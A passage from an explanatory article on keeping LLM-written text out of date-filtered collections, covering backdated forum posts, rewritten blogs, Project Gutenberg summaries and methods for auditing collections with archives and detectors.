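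Keeping only articles created before 2022 would exclude newer articles but not new paragraphs added to old ones, and a collector can't easily find those paragraphs afterwards. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) notes that AI-text detectors have serious limitations, and that some researchers look for changes in word frequencies instead. These changes can show that LLMs have influenced a large group of articles, but not whether an LLM wrote a given paragraph.

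The August 2022 Wikipedia dump on Graham-Cumming's list avoids the problem for anyone with a cutoff of 30 November 2022. Someone who needs only a few articles can more easily use Wikipedia's page history, which keeps every version with the time of the edit, and take the last version from before the cutoff. Copying an article's source text is safer than copying the displayed page, because Wikipedia displays old versions with the current text of any templates, the boxes and notices that many articles share.

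On a forum, the date at the top of a thread usually belongs to the first post. Suppose someone asks a question on Stack Overflow in 2013 and gets an answer in 2014. In 2024 another user edits that answer with a chatbot's help, and in 2025 a third user adds a new one. A collector who dates the whole page to 2013 would include both late additions. Checking posting dates would catch only the 2025 answer, because the edited answer keeps its 2014 date.

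Stack Overflow keeps the earlier versions of an answer, so a collector can recover the 2014 wording. Reddit marks most edited posts but doesn't show the earlier wording, so a collector would need a copy made before the edit. For either site, a copy of the thread saved in 2021 contains the pre-2022 wording of every post in it.

### Collections rebuilt from lists of links

People who build text collections often publish the web addresses instead of the text, usually because other people own the copyright. The list takes up little space, and anyone can use it to download the pages again. But a later download won't match the original, and the difference grows every year.

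OpenWebText, which Chen and colleagues treated as human-written, contains the 2019 text of pages linked on Reddit. Someone who ran the same procedure on the same links today would get the current text. The three-vote requirement would no longer mean much, because Reddit's users voted on the old text. The new collection would also be smaller, since many of the pages will have disappeared. Pages on sites that somebody still maintains are probably more likely to survive, and those sites are also where editing is most likely.

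The audit by El Lahib and colleagues is itself an example. They published their questions, search queries and addresses, and said when they did the work, but anyone who downloads the pages at those addresses to check the 33.2 per cent will find that some have changed again. Madler's list of company blog posts avoids this problem because it links to archived copies.

A collector who has only a list of old links can still look them up in Common Crawl or the Wayback Machine. If neither archive has a copy of a page from before the cutoff, the collector should leave that page out, however old its address.

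### Project Gutenberg's new summaries

The web page for a Project Gutenberg book can contain recent machine-written text even when a printed edition shows that the book itself is old. According to its help pages, Project Gutenberg added automatically generated summaries to most books' pages in September 2024 and adds them for new books about once a month. The software bases each summary on roughly the first 12,000 words of the book and writes in English whatever the book's language, so the page for a French novel can include a paragraph of machine-written English. In its newsletter for April to June, Project Gutenberg (2025) called the summaries "AI-generated" and said they were on almost every book's page.

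The Project Gutenberg page for Newby's *Forty-Five Years of Digitizing Ebooks*, a short history of the project, gives a release date of 18 October 2019, which would satisfy any cutoff from 2022. But the page opens with a long summary praising the book, labelled in brackets at the end as automatically generated. A crawler that saved this page in 2026 would store the summary along with the 2019 date.

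The summary is on the web page and not in the book's plain-text file, so using that file avoids these problems. Anyone who already has a crawl of the web pages can search for the note in brackets and delete the paragraph before it, though few sites label their machine-written text this way.

Project Gutenberg also occasionally corrects its books, and the page for Newby's history lists its latest update as June 2025. An old novel is still human-written after someone fixes a misprint. Someone who needs the exact wording from before the cutoff can usually find earlier versions in a folder on the site or, for changes since mid-2024, in the project's collection on GitHub.

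### Browser extensions that search before ChatGPT

Some browser extensions apply a date filter to every search. The best known is Slop Evader, which the artist and researcher Tega Brain released in 2025. "Slop" is slang for low-quality AI-generated material. The extension returns only results that the search engine dates to before 30 November 2022. Its page in Firefox's add-on directory, *Slop Evader* by Tega, listed 5,162 users in May 2026. A smaller extension, *OG Search* by ogsearchapp, applies the same cutoff to Google, DuckDuckGo, Bing, Reddit, Stack Overflow and several other sites.

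Brain's website said Slop Evader users could be sure that their results were "written or produced by the human hand". The news site 404 Media wrote that the extension "virtually guarantees your searches will be slop-free", as quoted in Slashdot's *Browser Extension 'Slop Evader' Lets You Surf the Web Like It's 2022*. Popular Science's *How to glimpse a pre-AI internet* reports that Brain, speaking more modestly in an interview, called limiting searches to material from before 2022 the "simplest, dumbest way" to refuse synthetic media.

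Alan Levine tried the extension and described the results on CogDogBlog (2025). It added a date limit to an ordinary Google search address, and he made a bookmark that did the same. One early search returned OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT, because the limit included 30 November itself. He then searched for Antigravity, a programming tool that Google had only just released. With the date limit on, Google still returned several results, with descriptions that mentioned Gemini 3, a model from November 2025. One of the sites apparently had a date in 2009, but Levine found no copies of it in the Wayback Machine.

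Levine's search was a hard test because every page about a new product is new. Someone who uses Slop Evader to look for advice on pruning roses will see far fewer mistakes, and the extension should still reduce the number of recent pages. But the audit covered Google and DuckDuckGo, and an extension that passes a date limit to either of them can't filter more accurately than that search engine's dates allow.

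## Machine text added later under old dates

A website's owner can also publish new text under an old date. The best-documented case involving LLMs is Physics Forums, a discussion site whose owner posted LLM-written replies under real members' names, with dates going back to about 2003.

### A language model in a thread from 2007

Greg Bernhardt started Physics Forums as a teenager in 2001, and its oldest surviving posts are from 2003. Its members mostly give students hints on their physics homework. The forum has kept the same web addresses and most of its old threads, which makes it an attractive source of conversation from before ChatGPT.

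In January 2025, two bloggers examined this archive in Hall of Dreams' *PhysicsForums and the Dead Internet Theory*. They began with a 2007 thread about the HP 50g graphing calculator. In one reply, a member called ravenprp described himself as a language model developed by OpenAI, which did not exist in 2007.

The profile of ravenprp listed 2,891 posts. In different posts, he claimed to be a university lecturer, a mechanical engineering student, a biologist and a hiring manager at a chemical plant. The account was apparently active for only seven months, from September 2006 to April 2007, but its posts were dated from three years before he joined to a year after he last logged in. A 2019 Wayback Machine copy of the profile lists only 74 posts, so someone must have added the other 2,817 later.

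An electrical engineering student wrote the original 74 posts. He wanted advice on books about MATLAB, a program for numerical work, and help with circuit problems. In one thread he now appears to answer his own question as a computer professional.

A forum member called Renormalize had nearly discovered this two months earlier, in November 2024, after noticing that the account Azntoon had posts dated 2022 but a last login in 2012. The members who discussed it decided that the database had a fault. The account's last login later changed to December 2022, which a new visit would not easily explain. Anyone who can insert posts into a database can presumably change a login date too, so an archived profile is better evidence than the live one.

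### Post numbers out of order

Physics Forums numbers its posts in order of creation, so a high number with an old date suggests that someone added the post later. The dates of neighbouring posts show roughly when. For example, if post 6,800,000 (an invented number) is dated May 2007 but the posts just before and after it are dated October 2023, someone added it around October 2023.

The bloggers plotted the numbers and dates of 30,000 randomly chosen posts. For almost all of the forum's history, the two rose together. Then, on 11 March 2023, a few new posts appeared with dates scattered across the previous two decades. A larger group followed in May, a still larger one in October, and the largest in January and February 2024.

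After excluding known imports and posts dated close to when they actually appeared, Hall of Dreams estimated that the forum contained 115,000 inserted posts written by LLMs. They made up 1.6 per cent of all posts and 3 per cent of the words, so they were nearly twice as long as the average post. The bloggers found at least 110 affected accounts, including those of early members and people who had posted only once. One inserted post, under Bernhardt's account, claimed that 0.999… does not equal 1.

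The 115,000 is an outside estimate that Bernhardt has not confirmed. Sampling error is probably not its main weakness. If 1.6 per cent of the 30,000 sampled posts were suspicious, the sample contained about 480 of them, and chance alone would put the total off by roughly 10,000 either way. The test also can't identify who wrote a post. A moderator who restores a deleted post or splits a thread can give genuine old text a new number. The bloggers may also have missed LLM-written posts, because they left out posts whose dates were close to the real ones.

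An owner who wanted to defeat the test could also give inserted posts the numbers of deleted ones.

### Summaries and question lists

The inserted replies were a small part of the machine-written text on Physics Forums. The site had also added LLM-written summaries at the top of old threads and lists of questions and answers at the bottom. When the bloggers counted these as well, they estimated that people had written only 66 per cent of the words on the site. The inserted replies made up 3 per cent, so the summaries and question lists must have made up about 31 per cent.

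Their word count for the calculator thread gives an idea of how this could happen:

| Part of the thread | Words | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 99 | LLM |
| Post by Springo | 38 | Person |
| Block from the news site Phys.org | 34 | Not a member of the forum |
| Post by Shinny_head | 11 | Person |
| Post by ravenprp | 164 | LLM |
| Question list | 260 | LLM |

People wrote 49 of the 606 words. Hall of Dreams put the LLM-written share at 92 per cent, but that includes the Phys.org block, which is probably just news links. Without it, the share is 86 per cent.

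Much of the added text was also wrong. The question list included explanations of the "GET" and "PUT" functions of the calculator's spreadsheet, which aren't in the manual, and the same mistake appeared in the summary. Someone who collected this thread as a sample of how people discussed calculators in 2007 would get mostly invented advice from more than a decade later.

Regular members had trouble noticing the question lists because the site hid them from anyone who was logged in. One member, AxelBoldt, complained about them in *Low-quality FAQ sections on closed threads*, and another at first took them for advertisements. Bing had already indexed the lists and was quoting one in its results for "timescape cosmology". Crawlers generally don't log in, so they could have stored text that regular members had never seen. Bernhardt removed the lists after the complaint.

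### What the owner admitted

When the bloggers first asked Bernhardt about the replies, he told them by email that he had experimented with AI answers from "test accounts" and that the answers were not good enough. He described an internal test of a bot for threads with no reply for more than a year. The bloggers doubted that this could explain 115,000 posts under the names of 110 existing users over almost a year.

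After forum members found the article, Bernhardt gave a fuller account in *Official Response to "Allegations of AI misuse in PF"*. He wrote that he had tried to counter declining engagement with the summaries, the question lists and bot replies to old threads that had no replies. He had posted the bot replies from real accounts that he "considered to be decade-old spammers", though he couldn't be certain that they were. He apologised, took sole responsibility and said that no other staff had known. He also said that he had removed all the generated material and that it would not return.

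Both sides therefore agree that the owner put LLM-written replies under real people's usernames. They disagree, or at least don't match, on several details:

| Subject | Bernhardt | The bloggers' evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Probably old spammers | A student with 74 ordinary posts, early members, and Bernhardt himself |
| Period | "The past several months" before early 2025 | Mostly March 2023 to February 2024 |
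| Threads | Old ones with no replies | The calculator thread also has a short post by a second person |
| Number of posts | Not given | About 115,000 |

Bernhardt may have been thinking of the summaries and question lists when he wrote "several months". He had also admitted in an email that his documentation "was not the best". The archived profile and the post numbers are probably more reliable than his memory of the accounts and the dates. Nobody has published a better estimate of the number of posts than the bloggers did.

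Either the summaries came back or Bernhardt never removed all of them. A copy of AxelBoldt's thread from November 2025 has a box labelled "AI Thread Summary" above the first post. A copy from April 2026 of pines-demon's thread *Allegations of AI misuse in PF*, in which members first discussed the article, has a similar box. Human readers can see the label, but software that extracts all the text from a page may well keep the summary and lose the label.

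### Which copies of the forum to trust

Copies of Physics Forums captured before March 2023 should contain none of the inserted posts, so filtering on capture date with either of the usual 2022 cutoffs avoids them. Filtering a later crawl by the date of each post can let them through because their dates were false, even though this method normally excludes new replies in old threads.

The inserted posts could have entered any crawl made between March 2023 and their removal in early 2025. A collection from 2024 may still contain them even if the live forum is now clean. If a researcher finds a suspicious reply dated 2006 in such a collection, its absence from the live forum is weak evidence that it was inserted, because forums delete posts for many reasons. If the reply is also missing from a 2022 copy of the same thread, someone almost certainly added it later.

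When no early copy is available, the collector can find the highest post number that existed at the cutoff, preferably from an archived page, and discard every post with a higher number. For a cutoff of 1 January 2022, a page that the Wayback Machine captured in the last days of December 2021 would work. This removes inserted posts without relying on their dates. It doesn't remove later edits, and the collector still has to separate the posts from the summaries and question lists around them.

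### Imports with genuine old dates

The post-number method would also discard many human-written posts. In 2022, Physics Forums merged with MathHelpBoards, another discussion site, and imported its archive of about 150,000 posts with their original dates. These posts also have high numbers and old dates, and they outnumber the estimated 115,000 LLM-written ones. Most of the posts flagged as machine-written would therefore be human-written.

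Bernhardt announced this import in *MathHelpBoards.com merges with PF*. The imported threads' titles begin with "MHB", so a collector can exempt them from the number test. The site matched the two sets of members by email address and username, and added a number to the names of those it couldn't match. An imported post may therefore have a slightly different username from the original.

These details about titles and usernames come from an "AI Thread Summary" on a later copy of the announcement, not from Bernhardt's own text.

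Other imports are even easier to recognise. The forum of Godot Engine, a free program for making video games, keeps posts from its previous question-and-answer site in a separate category, where they are marked as imports and nobody can start new posts.

Openness is a good sign, but the best check is to find the original posts. If they came from another site, archives should have copies of at least some of them at their old addresses. A collector could pick a hundred supposedly imported posts at random and look for each one in pre-2022 captures of MathHelpBoards. Some will be missing, but if the archives contain ordinary threads from the old site and none of the sampled posts, the posts probably didn't come from there.

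The text of a genuine import can still differ slightly from the original. For example, some equations failed to display after the merger. The archived version is therefore the better one to collect when both exist.

### Rewritten articles on a revived blog

The Unofficial Apple Weblog, or TUAW, was a popular blog about Apple products that ran from 2004 to 2015. In 2024 Yahoo sold its web address to Web Orange Limited, which MacRumors' *Apple Blog TUAW Returns With Stolen Graphics and AI-Generated Content* (2024) describes as an advertising agency in Hong Kong. The sale didn't include the old articles, but the new owner published altered versions of thousands of them, alongside new material rewritten from other Apple news sites.

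The company disclosed part of this. Engadget's *Apple blog TUAW returns as an AI content farm* (2024) quotes a page on the revived site claiming that its team "meticulously rewrote the content from archived versions available on archive.org", the Internet Archive's website. The page didn't mention AI, but MacRumors reported that the company had used it to rewrite the articles, and 404 Media's *A Beloved Tech Blog Is Now Publishing AI Articles* described the tool as a summariser.

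*The Unofficial Apple AI Weblog* (2024) reproduces comments from Adam Engst, of the Apple publication TidBITS, who suspected that the company had used a program to collect all the old TUAW pages from the Wayback Machine, have an AI tool rewrite them, and put the results on the new site. He found modern headlines attached to old articles on some of the oldest pages, which suggested that an automatic process had gone wrong.

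The bylines were no more reliable. Christina Warren, who had written for TUAW as a student, found her name on more than 1,500 articles, some dated 2004, three years before she joined. After she complained publicly, the site changed "Christina Warren" to "Mary Brown" and left the articles up. Engst found a 2014 article by Steve Sande about his favourite apps that was still in the first person but now credited to "Jeffrey Adams".

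Engst thought the company wanted visitors from search engines. Many other websites still linked to the old articles, but those links had been broken since the blog closed. Once those addresses had pages again, the links could improve the site's ranking in Google and bring in people who would see its advertisements. The owner of a revived site therefore has a reason to reproduce its old pages as well as publish new ones.

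A rewritten article like this is harder for a collector to detect than a page with a new date or an obvious update. Its address and topic are old, and its facts are mostly right for the period because the software started from a real article. A search for later facts, like the one El Lahib and colleagues made, would find little. Removing duplicates wouldn't reliably catch it either, because its wording differs from the original's.

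Requesting the nearest copy from the Wayback Machine is especially risky for a revived site. If the Wayback Machine stored an article in 2014 and not again until July 2024, a request for 31 December 2021 returns the rewritten 2024 copy because it is nearer to that date. Engadget hosts much of the original archive, so a collector can compare the two versions.

The company that revived TUAW had earlier bought iLounge, another Apple site, and filled it with low-quality articles, according to MacRumors. Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck* summarises Wired's investigations of abandoned websites. One man in Serbia ran more than 2,000 of them, including an official Vatican site and the site of Apple Daily, a famous Hong Kong newspaper. The summary describes AI-generated articles on these sites but doesn't establish that anyone gave them old dates. A collector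 who accepts everything from a respected old web address could still get text from a publisher who has only just bought the address.

### Newer text inside old books

Even a genuine old book can pick up later text on its way into a collection. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues encountered this when they trained TypewriterLM, a language model meant to know nothing from after 1913 (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026). They collected about 54 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98 per cent of it from scanned books in Harvard's libraries.

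The scans included text that libraries had added to the books, such as ownership stamps, mottoes, catalogue numbers and notes about donors. Processing for the web had also left web addresses and fragments of HTML. The researchers wrote rules to remove both kinds of text, along with prices and publishers' addresses from title pages and the names of editors and shorthand writers from court records. Some of those lines are as old as the books, but the researchers evidently preferred to lose a little genuine text. To remove badly scanned fragments, they also discarded any remaining paragraph shorter than 100 characters from the Harvard books, which probably removed many stamps too.

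Such text can affect a model if nobody removes it. Luo and colleagues mention another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

TypewriterLM's developers tested their filters by asking the model about historical events and having another language model mark the answers. One version gave the right year and another correct detail for 0.1 per cent of 1,168 events after 1913, or about one event. Under a looser standard that didn't require the year, it passed on 0.6 per cent, or about seven.

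These rates are low, but by the stricter standard the same version of the model recalled only 6.2 per cent of events from before its cutoff. A fact from 1950 could therefore be in the training text without the model being able to repeat it. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that modern social attitudes may also have leaked in without their test detecting them.

The researchers traced two of the leaked answers to their sources. One answer, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, apparently came from a series of reports on American mineral resources that started in 1882. The other, given by an earlier version of the model, was about the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and apparently came from the journal of the US House of Representatives, which started in 1789. The catalogue listed the year each series began, so later volumes passed the filter. This dating error is like the one in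 Google Books, and removing stamps and web addresses doesn't fix it. The researchers say that removing all later text remains difficult and that they plan finer filters.

A library stamp from 1950 matters little to someone who only wants to exclude LLM-written text, since a person almost certainly composed it. Software that corrects the scanned text is a more serious concern. Text-recognition programs make many mistakes in old books, and Luo and colleagues cite recent work that uses language models to correct them. A Victorian novel is still human-written after a model fixes a few misread letters, but the model may also modernise a spelling or replace an unfamiliar word with a common one. A linguist counting such words should use a transcription from before the cutoff or check a sample against the page images.

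## Auditing a date-filtered collection

Some text written after the cutoff will get past even a careful date filter. An audit estimates how much, and helps the collector decide which documents to replace or drop. It makes sense to start with the collection's records and the web archives, which are easy to check, and leave detectors and human readers for later.

### Group the documents, then sample each group

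The collector first labels each document with the kind of date that got it through the filter. A typical web collection will include documents with a capture date before the cutoff, dated versions from sites such as arXiv, and documents from datasets released before the cutoff. The rest will be pages fetched after the cutoff and kept because of an old URL or declared date.

Labelling can expose mistakes before anyone reads a page. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center analysed 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl and found a publication date field in the code of only about 10 to 15 per cent of the pages from each crawl. If a collection of ordinary web pages has a declared date for nearly every document, software probably guessed many of those dates, and the guesses belong in a separate group. Grouping won't reveal a wrong label, though.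 If someone fetched pages in 2024 and saved them without capture times in a folder called "2019 crawl", they will go into the wrong group.

Next, the collector draws a random sample of about the same size from each group. If a tenth of the collection is re-fetched, a simple random sample of 400 documents from the whole collection will include only about 40 re-fetched ones. With 400 from each group, the collector can estimate any share of a group to within five percentage points. Pages from the same site tend to have the same problems, so 400 pages from 40 sites are much less informative than 400 pages from 400 sites.

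A sample this small will often miss a problem confined to a few places. If one document in a thousand is a forum post that someone inserted later, a sample of 400 documents will contain none of these posts about two times in three. The post-number test is better for finding them because a program can run it on every post.

### Compare with an earlier copy

For each sampled page that first entered the collection after the cutoff, the collector looks for an older copy in Common Crawl or the Wayback Machine, extracts the text of both copies with the same software and compares them. Sentences found only in the newer copy were probably added after the older capture. This check catches pages that a chatbot has rewritten without adding new facts, which most other checks miss. The collector can then keep the older text and discard the newer.

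Comparing pages with older archived copies can't catch text that a program wrote before the older capture. It also leaves out pages with no older copy, which are the most suspicious because a page created in 2024 and backdated to 2014 can't have a 2021 copy. If 100 of the 400 sampled pages have no copy from before the cutoff, it is better to report them separately as unverified than to ignore them, since the result would then describe only the 300 safer pages.

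### Search for later facts and chatbot phrases

A program can search the collection for names and events from after the cutoff. For a cutoff of 1 January 2022, the search terms could include ChatGPT, the first images from the James Webb Space Telescope and the renaming of Twitter as X. Someone has to read the hits, because old texts can contain names that look new. "King Charles III" was the title of a play in 2014, eight years before Charles became king. Similarly, a page from 2019 can mention the 2024 Paris Olympics, though not the results.

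El Lahib and colleagues also told their judge to count later disclosures of secrets, which are easy to overlook. A page about a 2015 spying operation is late if nobody outside the agency knew of the operation until 2023.

Facts from after the cutoff are common in re-fetched pages, usually because someone updated the page. A page captured before the cutoff should contain none, so even one is a reason to check the original record to find out whether the capture time is wrong or the text came from another copy.

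The same search can include phrases that chatbots use about themselves, such as "as an AI language model" or "as of my last update". People leave these in when they paste a chatbot's answer without reading it. The search would find, for example, the Physics Forums reply in which a member from 2007 called himself an OpenAI language model. But anyone who reads the answer first will delete such phrases, so finding none is very weak evidence that the text is human-written.

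### OracleProto's check on what was left

In *OracleProto*, Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026) carried out a good audit of the text that remained after filtering. Like El Lahib and colleagues, they tested how well language models forecast events whose outcomes are now known, and they restricted web searches by date. They then had a second model read each search result and drop any that mentioned something after the cutoff, including scheduled events and speculation. They told it to drop a result when in doubt.

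Another model, GPT 6.1 Sol, checked a random sample of 10,000 results that the filter had kept for facts dated after the cutoff, this time allowing schedules and predictions. It flagged 137 results (1.37 per cent), and human reviewers confirmed all of them. The reviewers also checked 1,000 of the results that the model had passed and found no later facts.

The second review is the part most worth copying, because only it shows whether the model missed many results. Finding no misses in 1,000 results is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.37 per cent, or some 36 missed results among the 9,863 that the model passed. The share with later facts could then be about 1.7 per cent instead of 1.37.

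The filter achieved this low rate by being strict, and in a separate comparison it kept only 40 to 43 per cent of the search results. Some of the removals were plain errors. For example, it judged a page from September 2025 to be later than a cutoff in April 2026. Such losses are acceptable in a forecasting test, but someone building a collection of human writing would lose a lot of good text. The losses would also be uneven across subjects, because pages about elections and sport mention future dates more often than recipes do.

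This audit, like El Lahib and colleagues', checked for facts from after the cutoff date, not for LLM-written text. A chatbot's essay on the causes of the First World War would therefore pass. The first version of ChatGPT was trained mostly on text up to September 2021, so even an article it wrote in 2023 could easily contain no fact from after 2021.

### Testing a model trained on the collection

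Developers who train a model on a dated collection can also test what the model has learned. Besides asking their 1913 model about later events, Luo and colleagues measured the probability it gave to the words in descriptions of those events. Models trained on historical text gave lower probabilities to descriptions of events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly level.

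*Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a Classical Chinese model whose training text ends in 1840. It measures each model's surprise at events relative to that of a modern model. This relative surprise rose for later events even in models without the 1840 cutoff. One of them was trained on a collection that contained the work used for the test, and its surprise still rose by a factor of 1.09. Newer language may be harder for a model of old text to predict. The test is therefore weak evidence that a cutoff held and no evidence about who wrote the text.

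### Can the wording alone date a text?

Document dating software uses a text's wording to estimate when it was written. If it were accurate enough, it could identify a page from 2023 that carries a false date of 2014. *It's High Time* (2025), a survey of how computers handle questions about time, says that such software usually gives an answer to the nearest year or month, but an answer that specific can still be wrong.

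Kumar, Lease and colleagues (2012), in *Dating Texts without Explicit Temporal Cues*, estimated the dates of texts from their word frequencies. They divided history into equal periods and, for each one, pooled the Wikipedia biographies of people who were alive then. To date a new text, their program found the period whose word frequencies made the text most likely and returned that period's middle year. They removed dates and numbers first so that the program couldn't rely on them. On short stories published between 1798 and 2008, the median error was 17 years.

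That figure is probably worse than is possible now. The biographies all came from a 2010 copy of Wikipedia, so the program had learned which subjects belonged to each period but very little about how people wrote at the time. *Towards Effective Time-Aware Language Representation* (2024) describes a newer model trained to date New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 by choosing among 246 months or 7,475 days. News is the easiest material to date because an article about an election or a storm contains many clues to when it was written.

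For *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues built a date predictor to judge imitations of historical prose. It divides the timeline into 36 periods and gives a probability for each. They also trained a separate program to distinguish real historical passages from LLM imitations. They needed both because a machine-written passage can have the right style for its date.

None of these studies shows that software can reliably separate an ordinary page written in 2021 from one written in 2023. When a page mentions an event from after the cutoff, searching the text for such events is a simpler way to catch it. A few hundred words about pruning roses would show almost no measurable effect of two years of change in English. The largest change in web prose between those years may well be the spread of words that chatbots favour, and a program that relied on those words would be an LLM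 detector and make the same errors.

### Run detectors on each group

A detector can catch text that the earlier steps miss, such as a chatbot's essay that covers an old subject and has no archived copy. Its results are hard to interpret when LLM-written text is rare, because false alarms can far outnumber correct flags.

Several researchers have measured false alarms by running detectors on text from before ChatGPT, with very different results. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested a range of detectors on the same academic texts from 2018 to 2022 and found false-positive rates from under 1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Detectors that relied on how predictable each word was did worst. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) found that, before chatbots became popular, up to 2.2 per cent of each month's articles were flagged. It mentions article spinners,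 grammar correction and translation software as possible causes, besides detector error. *SnapJudge* (2026), which is about detecting AI text in mathematical papers, used a very strict threshold and flagged almost no old papers.

| Text treated as human-written | Detector | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv prose, 2018, 2019 and 2021 | *SnapJudge*, strict threshold | 0.003% |
| Proofs from the same years | The same | 0.008% |
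| English .com pages, first half of 2021 | Open Pangram, run by Pew Research Center | 1.1% |
| English-only pages, 2019 to 2021 | Open Pangram, run by Visokay and colleagues | 4.5% |
| Bilingual pages, 2019 to 2021 | The same | 28.5% |

The 1.1 and 4.5 per cent rates differ even though they come from the same open detector and the same archive. The mix of sites probably doesn't explain the gap, because Pew Research Center found even lower rates on .org, .edu and .gov pages. The most likely reason is a difference in what counted as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero, a commercial detector, rarely flagged essays from before ChatGPT when only its "AI" label counted. When "mixed" labels and less confident results also counted, the false-positive rate rose about tenfold. A collector therefore needs a false-positive rate measured on similar text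 with the same settings, not one taken from a company's website or someone else's paper.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but usually misses more LLM-written text. Detectors can also miss LLM-written text that has been reworded. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), they caught fewer than 4 per cent of AI-written abstracts after software had reworded them to seem human. Pangram flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64 per cent of the versions that an AI tool had lightly edited. Before counting such flags as errors or successes, the collector has to decide whether a page written by a person and tidied up by a chatbot still counts as human-written.

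### Have people read the disagreements

Human readers are the most expensive part of an audit, so they should read the documents on which the other checks disagree. If a detector flags a re-fetched page but a 2020 capture has the same words, the text almost certainly didn't come from a chatbot, and a reader can look for what caused the flag, such as a template or a bad translation. If comparing a page with an older capture shows that it was completely rewritten in 2024 but the detector doesn't flag it, the detector may have missed a chatbot's rewrite, or a person may have revised the page.

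Underwood and colleagues report from earlier work that people could tell real historical passages from LLM imitations when they saw the two together, but couldn't necessarily rate a passage on its own. Comparing an old web page with its newer version is probably also easier than judging the newer version alone, though the task is not quite the same.

This step catches errors in the earlier ones, such as a quotation that the program wrongly labeled as a later fact. It misses documents that every check has wrongly passed, so the readers should also get a random sample of unflagged documents, as in Ma and colleagues' audit. Even then, readers can't identify fluent LLM prose with certainty, and some pages will stay undecided.

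### A collection of a million documents

A hypothetical collection shows why the grouping is useful. It contains 1,000,000 documents, of which 900,000 are true captures from before the cutoff. Suppose 0.01 per cent of these are LLM-written, about the rate at which Pangram 4 flagged old pages in Visokay and colleagues' study. The other 100,000 are copies fetched again after the cutoff. Suppose 4.6 per cent of them contain LLM-written text, the earlier illustrative figure for old addresses.

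The collector runs a detector with a sensitivity of 72 per cent and a false-positive rate of 4.5 per cent, roughly the rates Visokay and colleagues found for the open Pangram model on English text.

| Group | Documents | LLM-written | Flags | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True captures | 900,000 | 90 | 40,561 | 65 |
| Re-fetched | 100,000 | 4,600 | 7,605 | 3,312 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 4,690 | 48,166 | 3,377 |

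LLMs wrote 0.47 per cent of the whole collection, and 98 per cent of that text is in the tenth that was re-fetched. The detector flags 4.8 per cent of all documents, but only 7 per cent of its flags are correct. True captures receive 84 per cent of the flags, although they contain almost no LLM-written text. Someone checking the flagged documents in random order would therefore spend most of their time on human-written pages from 2019.

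Deleting everything the detector flags removes about 44,800 human-written documents and leaves 1,313 LLM-written ones. Deleting the re-fetched group instead removes 95,400 human-written documents but leaves only 90 LLM-written ones. A better option is to replace the re-fetched pages with older copies from the archives, which also keeps much of the human writing.

### Correcting for detector error

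The share of documents that a detector flags is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false-positive rate.

Solving for the true share gives the usual correction:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the invented collection, the unrounded flagged share is 4.817 per cent. Subtracting 4.5 leaves 0.317, and dividing by 0.675 (0.72 minus 0.045) gives 0.47 per cent, which is correct. But the result depends on a small difference between two larger numbers. If the collector wrongly takes the false-positive rate to be 4.0 per cent, the same flags give an estimate of about 1.2 per cent, roughly two and a half times the correct figure. A mistaken rate of 5.0 per cent gives a negative share, which is impossible, so the collector can tell that something is wrong.

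Running the detector on only a sample adds more uncertainty. Even if the error rates were known exactly, a sample of 10,000 documents would give the corrected estimate a 95 per cent margin of about ±0.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.47 itself.

Sensitivity matters less here, but a collector can easily overestimate it. Visokay and colleagues left out a test collection related to the open detector's training data. If they had included it, the detector's apparent sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text would have risen from about 72 to 90 per cent, and their estimates of the amount of AI text would have been about a fifth too low.

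Grouping makes the correction much more reliable because an auditor can measure the false-positive rate on the true captures. In the example, the detector flags 4.5 per cent of the true captures and 7.6 per cent of the re-fetched pages. Dividing the difference of 3.1 percentage points by 0.675 gives 4.6 per cent, the right answer for the re-fetched group. Using the mistaken false-positive rate of 4.0 per cent would change the divisor to 0.68 and still give about 4.6 per cent, although the same error more than doubled the estimate for the whole collection.

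This works only if the detector makes false alarms equally often in both groups. False-alarm rates can differ widely between kinds of page, and Visokay and colleagues' rates for English-only and bilingual pages were 24 percentage points apart. With a gap that large, if the re-fetched group had 13 percentage points more bilingual pages than the other group, the results would differ by about 3.1 points even if neither group contained LLM-written text. The collector should compare pages in the same language and, as far as possible, from the same kinds of site.

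### What two flags, or none, can support

A good audit result is often a very small count, which can leave the true rate several times higher than the observed one. The Pangram 4 check of pages from before 2022 flagged two of 20,100, or 0.01 per cent, but the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is about 0.036 per cent, or 360 documents in a million. At that higher rate, a sample of this size would contain about seven flagged pages on average, and one sample in forty would still contain two or fewer.

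That limit applies to pages the detector would flag. If Pangram 4 catches 87 per cent of LLM-written text, as it did on the English test collection, the limit for all LLM-written pages rises to about 0.041 per cent. At the 71 per cent that Visokay and colleagues measured on non-English text, it is about 0.051 per cent. The two flags set no limit on kinds of machine-written text that the detector doesn't recognise. The sample also included extra pages from prominent sites, so the limit is only approximate for the web as a whole.

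When an audit finds nothing, the limit depends almost entirely on how many documents somebody checked:

| Documents checked, none LLM-written | Highest share still plausible |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.37% |
| 10,000 | 0.037% |

Reading 400 re-fetched pages is enough to notice that several per cent of them are LLM-written. Confirming the 0.01 per cent rate assumed for the true captures would require checking about 37,000 documents and finding that none were LLM-written, using a method that almost never misses such text.

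## What the cutoff throws away, and when to use it

Deleting everything captured after the cutoff removes a lot of human writing along with the machine-written text. Some of that human writing is new, and the rest is older text that no crawler stored until after the cutoff. Dataset builders can recover the older text if they find better evidence of when it was written. But a 2025 date can't show that a person wrote the text, so keeping newer text requires evidence about its author.

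### How much human writing goes

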